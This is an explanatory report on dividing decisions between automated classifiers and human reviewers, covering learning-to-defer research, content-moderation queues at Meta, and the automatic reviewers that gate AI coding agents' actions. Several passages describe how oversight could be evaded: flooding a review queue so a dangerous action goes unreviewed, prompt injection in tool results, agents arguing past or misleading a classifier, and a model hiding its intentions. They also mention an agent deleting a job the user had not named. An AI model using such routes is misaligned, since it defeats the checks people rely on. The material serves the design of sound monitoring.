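where n₁ is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n₂ is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a run of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after 10 cases. It is down to 85% after 75 cases and about 72% after 100, and then levels off at 70%.

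FALCON also has upper and lower limits on the share of cases it defers to a person. If it defers too often during training, a penalty on each deferral grows until the share is back within the limits. This penalty does the same job as λ in the budget calculation above. If it defers too rarely, a second penalty pushes the share up. To have the software decide about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues set the limits for the person's share at 55% and 65%.

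They tested the method on photographs and medical images. The table shows accuracy on a set of photographs in 100 categories, averaged over different ways of dividing the work between the software and the person. Each method was trained on the fatigue pattern it would face.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 |
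| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 72.4 | 67.4 |

Allowing for fatigue gained less than a point when fatigue was slight and five points when it was heavy. FALCON also came first when Zhang and colleagues based the decline in accuracy on a 1997 study of breast X-ray reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases. That curve is more realistic, but the reviewer is still simulated, and the simulation treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery until the next session.

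A bigger obstacle to using FALCON on agent actions is that it counts all errors equally. When dangerous actions are rare, that would reward software for letting nearly everything run. The experiments also favored people, because the software alone got only 65% of the photographs right. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, was far better than its human testers at stopping dangerous commands. With reviewers like those testers, such a method would probably learn to escalate very little, even when they were well rested.

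### Dividing cases among several reviewers

Alves and colleagues deal with unequal costs and fixed capacities in the fraud experiment mentioned earlier. Their method, DeCCaF, uses both the model that predicts each analyst's accuracy and a classifier that estimates how likely each case is to be fraud. An assignment program then divides a whole batch of cases among the analysts and the classifier without exceeding any one's limit.

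Assigning cases in a batch can work better than giving each one, as it arrives, to the best available reviewer. Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of dangerous database commands and 80% of dangerous emails, while reviewer B catches 60% and 75%, and each has time for one more item. If an email arrives first, it goes to A, who is better at emails, leaving the database command for B. If both items are dangerous, the reviewers catch an average of 1.40 of the two. Giving A the database command and B the email raises that average to 1.65.

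Alves and colleagues set limits for each batch because work that is balanced over a month can still exceed what reviewers can handle on a given day. They also argue that a fixed penalty for each deferral works poorly when staff keep different schedules. An operator who uses a penalty would therefore have to recalculate it for each shift.

The experiment used a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each handled about a tenth of them. The table shows weighted errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 wrong rejections.

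| How the alerts were handled | Alerts on 5% of honest applicants | Alerts on 15% of honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every one | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides every one | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Assign at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available decision-maker, one case at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF was clearly better than the case-by-case method in five of six scenarios, which varied the number of alerts and the penalty for a wrong rejection. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. The models there couldn't predict which analysts would be right, so the assignment program had little basis for choosing among them. The case-by-case method also used a different model of the analysts, so it isn't clear how much of DeCCaF's advantage comes from assigning cases in batches.

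Because the simulated analysts never tired, they were as accurate on the last case within their limit as on the first. The experiment therefore can't show where to set the limit. It also doesn't test what happens when analysts learn they are getting the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues warn that giving the best analyst the hardest cases could make that analyst look worse than colleagues with easier work. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply data for retraining.

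### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

A fixed fatigue curve will be wrong for some people. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick found nine volunteers whose accuracy at labelling photographs fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. Simple attention checks may therefore miss a substantial decline.

Their method learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and accounts for whether their recent answers were right. In tests with simulated people based on three of those volunteers, the combined accuracy of person and software was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the volunteers' real answers, though the third volunteer's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

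They also tested the method on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The method again did better than the one that ignored time. But they exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between the methods easier to see, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a hospital could expect.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a harder case, where people's availability changes as well as their accuracy. In its most demanding tests, a simulated expert could drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. An operator with reviewers on different shifts would also see availability and accuracy change, though probably less extremely.

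All these methods require an estimate of how often the reviewer is right, which can come only from cases that are sent to the reviewer and later verified. Mou and colleagues note that software that rarely defers to a person may not detect when that person has recovered. Approval queues make this worse because nobody rechecks most approved actions.

However, feedback on recent answers added at most 0.36 percentage points in the photograph tests, because the person's accuracy could mostly be predicted from the time elapsed in the session. If reviewers of agent actions are as predictable, an operator could get much of the benefit from a timetable that raises the lower threshold late in a session. Feedback helped more when the simulated person had an unexpected lapse, but it still added only about 0.6 points.

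## How do content platforms decide which posts people review?

Human reviewers can check only a tiny share of what users post on social media. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms' experience is useful for overseeing AI agents partly because it shows that escalations arrive unevenly, which can't be seen in daily totals, and that a queue can become very slow well before it exceeds the reviewers' capacity.

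### From harm score to review queue

Platforms usually score each post for likely harm and apply the same two thresholds as an agent monitor, except that they remove posts instead of blocking actions. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes automatically removing posts that are extremely likely to violate its rules, which makes reviewers less likely to see minor reports about posts that few people are viewing.

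Meta (2024) ranks posts for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than by order of arrival. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or plainly harmless.

Ranking posts by model score can be useful even when no single threshold works well. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022, and about 0.29% were hateful. At any threshold, the detection models either flagged many acceptable tweets or missed much of the hate, mainly because they scored merely offensive tweets similarly to hateful ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Reviewers who checked only that 3.2% would find one hateful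 tweet in roughly every 22, compared with one in about 345 if they picked tweets at random.

Twitter seems to have made little use of this. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Tonneau and colleagues then simulated reviewers who started with tweets that had both a high hate score and a lot of early engagement. At reported staffing levels, the reviewers would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue. The researchers conclude that the shortage of reviewers mattered more than the limits of the software.

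### What platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their reasons for each moderation decision to a public database and to publish regular summary reports. The largest platforms' reports must include error rates for automated moderation and the number of moderators for each EU language. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish their thresholds, and Meta has announced higher thresholds without giving values.

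Meta publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put this at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. At this scale, even small error rates affect many people. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

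The precision of removals is different from the precision of a review queue, and it doesn't measure how many violations a platform misses. A platform could reach 99% precision by removing only the most blatant violations. The closest public measure of misses is prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. Meta estimates prevalence from labelled samples, so the figure can change when the labelling changes.

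Appeals reveal some errors. Under the Act, a platform can't decide users' complaints by software alone, and users can then take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It has accepted disputes about posts left up as well as posts taken down, so it can find both kinds of error. But appeals probably understate the number of mistakes, because many people won't bother to appeal.

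Authorities can also demand action on particular posts. In its August 2025 report on Facebook under the Act, Meta (2025) counts 1,965 orders from EU countries' authorities to act against illegal content, including 407 about fraud and scams and 391 about hateful conduct. Meta removes far more posts than that on its own initiative.

### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in ten might be mistakes. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity content. For lesser violations, it would rely more on user reports before it acted.

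Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and gave other classifiers more information. Meta also raised the thresholds for automatic removal and sometimes required more than one layer of review. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a later reduction of more than 75%.

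Some of this drop would have happened without any improvement in judgment, because Meta was also removing less. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the number of wrong removals rises and falls with total removals, even if precision stays the same. Precision on Facebook seems to have risen from between 80% and 90% to just over 90%, but the earlier range is a rough estimate that leaves out large-scale spam, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

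Raising a threshold should also let more harmful posts through. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, except violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines Meta's quarterly reports with its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
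| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | increased | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta says its efforts to reduce mistakes caused some of the early increase, but labelling and the news also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the total increase those efforts explain. Social Media Today argues that Meta is exposing more people to harmful posts that its systems could have removed. Meta could have isolated the effect better by raising the thresholds in some randomly chosen places first and comparing prevalence there with the rest.

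Meta has also been moving work from people to AI. In early 2025 it began using language models to remove posts from review queues when the models were highly confident the posts broke no rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still making the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts. In early tests, one system caught over twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Press reports collected in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) suggest AI could replace most of Meta's reviewers.

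Automation can also fail on a large scale. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals for what the company calls a very brief period.

### Why a fixed threshold causes delays

A fixed threshold doesn't control how many items arrive in a given hour or how many reviewers are working. The effect on waiting times is easiest to see with one reviewer who clears 25 items an hour on average. If arrivals are random and review times vary in the standard way (an exponential distribution), the long-run average time from an item's arrival to its decision is

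average time in hours = 1 ÷ (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 24 | 96% | 60 minutes |
| 25 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 20 arrivals to 24 adds a fifth to the work but makes the delay five times as long. The review itself takes 2.4 minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Delays build up even though the reviewer can keep up overall, because bursts of arrivals create a backlog and the reviewer can't work ahead during quiet spells.

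The invented company's reviewer can clear 12 actions an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day. If 48 escalations arrive at random times over the day, the average time to a decision is 10 minutes. With 88, the average would approach an hour if that rate continued for long enough. An operator who needs quick decisions therefore has to plan for far fewer than 96 escalations a day.

Real arrivals are often more uneven than this, and a threshold that suits the average hour is then too low during a rush and too high afterwards. Suppose 32 of the 48 escalations come in the two hours after a software release. The reviewer clears 24 of them in that time, and the last of the remaining eight waits about 40 minutes. For the other six hours the reviewer has little to do, yet borderline actions below the threshold still run without review.

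### Testing changes on a simulated queue

Meta built a simulator to predict review delays before changing its review system. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues explain in *QUEST* (2021) that the standard formulas for predicting delays fail because arrivals and staffing keep changing. Live experiments are also hard to interpret, because each reviewer may work on several queues and a change to one affects the others. The simulator replays past posts with their review times, the reviewers' schedules and skills, and the growth in each post's views. Analysts then change one thing and compare the results.

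In one example, they tested moving a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas.

| | Reviewer hours available | Hours of work | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

About 3% more work would have made decisions take seven times as long. The delay before the move is much shorter than the hour expected with a single reviewer at 96%, probably in large part because many reviewers share the work and one is nearly always about to finish. A company with several small review teams could shorten delays by letting them share a queue, as long as they can all judge the same actions.

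Makhijani and colleagues also tested ways to order a queue. One formula sets each case's priority to its predicted chance of needing escalation, plus a term that grows as the case waits. Giving more weight to waiting time reduced missed deadlines but slowed decisions on the cases most likely to need escalation. In another test, reviewers either took the most important group of queues first or divided their time between groups by fixed percentages. Taking the most important group first prevented more harm when there were few reviewers, but fixed percentages did better when there were more.

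They ran similar tests to choose the scores below which people should check the classifier's decisions. As people checked a larger share of its decisions, fewer errors remained in the most severe category. Meta hid the scales on most of its charts, so these results show the direction of each effect but not its size.

### Lykouris and Weng's admission rule

The threshold that keeps reviews within a fixed budget depends on a forecast of the queue. Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm, BACID, that instead adjusts the threshold continually based on the current length of the queue.

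In their model, the software can see a post's type, meaning features such as its wording or format, but only a reviewer can see how harmful it is. Each post has a cost for every period that it stays up, which is positive for harmful posts and negative for worthwhile ones. It also has a lifetime, after which nobody views it. When a post arrives, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It makes a provisional decision, removing the post if the average cost for its type is positive and leaving it up otherwise.
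2. It estimates the loss from leaving that decision to the machine. This is the expected loss per period, r, times the lifetime, ℓ. The value of r is the smaller of two amounts, the expected harm from keeping the post and the expected loss from removing it.
3. It counts the posts of the same type already waiting, Q, as a measure of the congestion that another review would add.
4. It sends the post for review only if β × r × ℓ is at least Q, where β is a constant that converts losses into queue length.
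5. When a reviewer is free, it picks the type with the largest queue after weighting each queue by how quickly reviewers can handle that type. The reviewer gets the oldest post of that type.
6. The reviewer's decision replaces the provisional one.

Lykouris and Weng set β to 1 ÷ √(number of types × longest lifetime). With two types of post and a lifetime of 800 periods, β is 1/40. A post with an expected loss of 0.4 per period then scores 0.4 × 800 ÷ 40 = 8, so it gets a review if no more than eight posts of its type are waiting. A post with an expected loss of 0.1 scores 2, so it gets a review only if no more than two are waiting. The expected loss a post needs to get a review therefore rises as the queue grows and falls as reviewers catch up.

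#### Compared with using only machines or only people

Lykouris and Weng use an example to show why neither leaving every post to the machine nor sending every post to people works well. One post arrives every period, and reviewers can handle half of them. Leaving every post to the machine loses rℓ per period. Sending every post to people loses at least two thirds of that over a long run, because the queue keeps growing until reviewers are judging posts that nobody is viewing any more. If reviews were instant, the best policy would have people review half the posts and would lose rℓ/2 per period on the rest.

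For both policies, the gap from the ideal grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. BACID's gap grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so if posts stay relevant four times as long, the upper bound on its gap only doubles. Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed deterministic policy can improve on this square-root growth in every case. They also show that any fixed threshold that doesn't admit everything can do as badly as the machine alone, because every arriving post might fall outside the review band.

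In a simulation where the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two, BACID's average loss stayed close to the ideal for every post lifetime tested, while the alternatives generally got worse as lifetimes grew. One alternative used advance information about changes in arrivals and staffing to adjust its admissions, but it did not account for the actual queue and did much worse than BACID. Setting different thresholds for busy and quiet hours may therefore leave much of the delay.

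In other simulations, reported in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), moderation systems that used feedback to adjust their mix of interventions as conditions changed had the lowest overall losses in both scenarios tested.

All this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. BACID also assumes that reviewers are always right and never tire, and that the platform knows how long each post will stay relevant.

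#### Why the average score isn't enough

BACID uses the expected loss from an unreviewed decision because the average cost of a type of post can be misleading. Suppose 20% of the posts of one type have a cost of 10 and the other 80% have a cost of −5. The average is −2, so the machine leaves them all up, and the harmful 20% cause an expected loss of 2 per post per period. In another type, half the posts have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of −1. The average is zero, exactly on the borderline, but the expected loss is only 0.5.

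Two thresholds around zero would send the borderline type to reviewers but might not send the other type, even though reviewing that type prevents four times as much loss. The same can happen with agents if a monitor rates actions by average severity. Scripts that usually do nothing important but occasionally delete a database could get lower severity scores than edits that are often slightly wrong. Setting thresholds on a calibrated probability of danger, with a separate loss assigned to each severity class, avoids most of this problem.

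### Reviews that teach the model

The best way to score posts changes as people find new ways to break the rules. Meta combines many risk models into one ranking score, and *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how it keeps that score up to date. The system uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns from the results of its own choices while in use, to give more weight to the models that are currently more reliable. Avadhanula and colleagues report that this improved Meta's main measure of moderation.

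According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta's method uses optimism to handle uncertainty. When there is little data about a kind of post, the method sets its estimate of the potential harm near the top of the plausible range, which makes a review more likely. Each review then narrows the range. This usually works well, but Lykouris and Weng found a case where optimism alone fails.

In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos stay relevant for a much shorter time. Text posts therefore always have the longer queue, and reviewers never reach a video. The software learns only from reviewed posts, so it never learns that videos are usually harmful, and it leaves them all up. Each choice to review a text post looks sensible, because a mistake on a text post does more damage over its longer lifetime.

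Their solution is to choose some reviews for what the software can learn from them. If the software can't determine whether a type of post is harmful on average, one post of that type goes into a special queue, which reviewers handle first. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it can't use up all the reviewers' capacity. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the purely optimistic version never had a video reviewed, while the new version learned early on that videos were usually harmful.

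A platform may have far too many types of post to keep a separate queue for each. Lykouris and Weng's final version groups types with similar review times into shared queues and uses features that posts share to apply what it learns about one type to others.

An operator of AI agents could have the same blind spot after giving agents a new tool. If the monitor scores the tool's first calls as harmless, nobody reviews them, so wrong scores go uncorrected. Reserving one place in the queue for unfamiliar kinds of action would add little work. At the invented company, four such reviews a day would take 20 minutes.

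### Posts spread while they wait, but agents stall

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the machine's provisional decision stands while a post waits for review. A harmful post that the machine left up keeps gaining views, so delay does the most harm with the worst posts. Harm can also grow when people review an agent's action only after it has run. For example, if the agent has made a private file public, more people may open it every hour.

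An action held for approval does no damage while it waits, but the agent has to wait too, even though most held actions are harmless. With 48 held actions a day and an average of 10 minutes for each decision, the invented company would lose eight hours of agents' time a day. With 88 held actions a day and an average of an hour for each decision, it would lose 88 hours a day. Some agents can work on another part of the task in the meantime, which would reduce the loss.

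Reviewers of actions that have already run should usually start with those doing the most harm. Reviewers of held actions can instead start with those that are most urgent and quickest to check, such as a repair to a website that is down, and leave a suspicious deletion for later. An operator may still prefer to put the riskiest held actions first if reviewers tire during the day.

Queue length is also a less reliable warning sign when people review agent actions than when they review posts. Users can keep posting no matter how long the moderation queue gets, but an agent waiting for approval may send nothing more. If 20 agents each stop after one request, the queue can't exceed 20, even if every agent has been stuck for hours. An operator should therefore use waiting times to decide when to raise the lower threshold.

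If the threshold rises when reviewers are busy, an attacker who controls an agent could send harmless requests until the queue is so long that a dangerous one no longer qualifies for review. When an item isn't reviewed, BACID makes whichever automatic decision has the lower expected loss. An operator can do the same by blocking unreviewed actions that could cause serious damage and letting only the mild ones run. A separate limit on each agent's requests would also stop one compromised agent from filling the queue for all the others.

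## Which actions should always reach a person, and which need not?

Simple rules can settle some actions without a risk score, such as letting an agent read a file in its own project or blocking it from posting a password on a public website. The monitor then scores only the actions whose danger depends on the details. A person should decide on the few actions that could do severe and lasting damage, whatever their score. Coding tools now send most of the rest to an automatic reviewer, which is probably safer than having a typical user approve each step, though the evidence from real work is weak.

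### Sorting actions by rule

Four questions are enough to sort most actions:

- Can someone undo it, and how quickly?
- How bad is the worst plausible outcome?
- Does it affect people or systems beyond the user's own?
- Did the user ask for this particular action?

Reid and colleagues similarly would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. If any one of these traits required human review, the queue would be too long. The invented company's 80 or so irreversible actions a day, most of them routine, would alone take nearly seven hours to review at five minutes each. Requiring a person only when an action is both severe and hard to undo leaves far fewer actions to review.

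In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, Yoon (2026) would give an agent more freedom on work that is easy to check, but where mistakes are hard to undo, than on work that is hard to check but easy to undo. This makes sense for code, because tests can run before a change takes effect. It makes less sense for deleting data, because checking afterwards only confirms that the data is gone.

A user's request can sometimes replace an approval, but only if it covers the action itself. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user hadn't said which job to cancel, and the one the agent chose could have belonged to a colleague.

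The table applies the four questions to ten actions at the invented company. "Score" means the monitor rates the action and the two thresholds determine what happens next.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Worst plausible outcome | Reaches beyond the user's systems? | Did the user ask for it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Nothing to undo | Minor | No | By implication | Run |
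| Edit a file in the project | Yes, in minutes | Minor | No | Yes | Run |
| Install a software package already on the project's list | Mostly | Moderate | Downloads only | By implication | Run |
| Delete one shared branch that the user named | With effort | Moderate | Yes, colleagues | Yes, exactly | Run |
| Install a package that a web page recommended | Not if it has stolen data | Severe | Yes | No | Score |
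| Change a setting on a test server | Yes | Moderate | No | In general terms | Score |
| Delete every shared branch that matches a pattern, after a request to "clean up old branches" | With effort | Serious | Yes, colleagues | Vaguely | Person |
| Email a customer in the agent's own words | No | Moderate | Yes | The topic only | Person |
| Delete rows from the live customer database | Only from a backup | Severe | Yes, customers | Yes | Person |
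| Post an access key on a public site | No | Severe | Yes | Irrelevant | Block |

The two branch deletions might use almost the same command and differ only in what the user said. The database deletion goes to a person even though the user asked for it, because the user described a result and may not have seen the command. A missing condition in that command could delete every row instead of a few.

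Rules like these work only when the type of action reveals its effect. An instruction to run a Python script, for example, may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which describes the automatic reviewer in the coding tool Cursor. Rules also leave too many cases for one person to review. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the sandbox handled 9,280 of 10,000 actions, but the other 720 would still have taken a reviewer 60 hours at five minutes each.

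### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. It has since become the usual starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. File reads and text searches run at once, as do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip every later step.
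2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a quick filter. This is a language model that gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.
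6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and Claude Code asks the user. If the session has no user to ask, as in a scheduled job, it ends.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger the last step, calling the user. The full classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if false blocks were evenly spread, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty of them. False blocks probably cluster, because a blocked agent may try something similar, but a call to the user usually means that the agent keeps attempting something the classifier blocks. The call therefore protects against persistent attempts, but not against a dangerous action that the classifier allows the first time, because that action never reaches a person.

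The slower check starts with more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (by switching off logs, for example), using untrusted code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists, and for evidence that the user authorised the action. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as authorisation.

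Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that, by default, the classifier treats only the working folder and the online copies of the project linked to it as trusted. A company has to add its own storage and web domains, or the classifier will block routine internal work.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue its way past the check. It removes the tool results because they may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. But when an agent deletes a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.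 Showing it only the agent's actions led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Some actions are not left to the classifier's judgment. Claude Code asks the user before deleting certain critical folders and before using any tool that the user or their organisation has marked for approval. The classifier should also never approve certain other actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Anthropic explains that a user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

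Some of Anthropic's customers draw the line in similar places. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own code but checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies every step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their experiences are weak evidence that auto mode is safe. But they show that satisfied users still personally check severe actions and actions that reach other people.

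### Did auto mode prevent more harm than manual approval?

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). A model scored the sessions, all from accounts that had agreed to share data, from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scoring at least 7, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Unrequested harm was also less common in auto mode at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

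These percentages don't show how often harm occurred per session, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of each group its systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would have involved serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Nothing suggests that the flag rates differed this way, but the published figures don't rule it out.

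Besides the problem that users chose their own mode, "manual approval" doesn't always mean that a person saw the harmful command. Many users had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody was checking before.

The experiment with paid testers avoids some of these problems because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, and the classifier again did far better. Together, the two results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than permission prompts as most people use them. They don't show that it is safer than careful review, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action.

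### The automatic reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor

The automatic reviewers from OpenAI and Cursor, both called Auto-review, return a blocked action to the agent with an explanation, and Claude Code does the same. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of seven denials by OpenAI's reviewer, the agent found a safer way to continue after four and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can read a script that the agent wants to run. Its designers tested it on invented attacks and on 6,122 labelled actions from their own developers' sessions. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four, they took the split as a sign that their policy was unclear and tightened the policy.

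| | What the reviewer checks | Share it blocks | How often the user has to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Actions that no fixed rule settles | 0.4% of harmless actions in a test | The agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default |
| Codex (April 2026) | Requests to leave the sandbox | About 1% | About 3 times in 10,000 actions, or 200 times less often than with manual approval |
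| Cursor | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers | About 4% | At least once in about 7% of chats |

The figures in the last column use three different units, so they can't be used to rank the products. If a typical session has about 30 actions, Codex interrupts roughly 1% of sessions, compared with Cursor's 7%. But OpenAI's figures come from its own staff and Cursor's from all its users, and the sandboxes differ. A low figure also doesn't show that a reviewer is good, since one that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. At the invented company, the Codex ratios would leave a person three questions a day instead of 720.

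Figures for missed dangers are harder to find. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer. They add that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

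A user sometimes needs to overrule one of these reviewers. In Codex, the user's approval covers only the exact action denied, for a single retry, and the reviewer checks the retry too. OpenAI says the reviewer can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Such narrow approvals keep a user from allowing every Python script by approving one.

### Approving plans and batches

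People can also review larger units than a single action. *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent can explore the project but can't edit it until the user approves a plan. The user makes one decision about the overall approach, where they know what they want, instead of dozens about single actions. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, though not necessarily because they have spotted a danger.

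An agent may depart from its plan when something fails, or read a planted instruction after the user has approved the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Plan approval therefore works best when the monitor keeps checking each action against the plan and treats any action outside it as something the user didn't ask for.

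People may also accept too much of what the agent proposes. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in statistical analysis work with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

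That study suggests that approving an agent's plan is weak evidence of independent judgment. The specialists weren't wrong to go along with the agent, since both answers were reasonable, and they might have resisted a dangerous proposal. An operator could have the agent present two options without recommending either, at least for the decisions that matter most.

Batching lets the agent finish a piece of work and then show all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because related actions are easier to judge side by side. A reviewer who reads 30 draft emails to customers in one sitting will notice that one of them offers an unusual refund. Batching suits drafts and staged changes, which have no effect until someone releases them. Batching also makes careless approval easier, as it did for the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed 50 denials in ten seconds. The reviewer should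 be able to reject one item without holding up the rest, and severe actions should not be batched.

### Undo periods and later review

An undo period makes an irreversible action temporarily reversible. For example, a mail system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days. This moves an action to a safer row of the table without requiring approval. But the delay prevents harm only if a person or another monitor checks the action before the period ends, so a ten-minute hold doesn't help with emails sent at night if the reviewer arrives at nine in the morning.

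With such a period, reviewing an action afterwards can be nearly as valuable as approving it beforehand. With the invented costs and a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions, the lower threshold was 0.067%. If reviewing afterwards can still reverse 80% of the loss, that threshold rises only to about 0.083%, and agents don't have to wait for approval.

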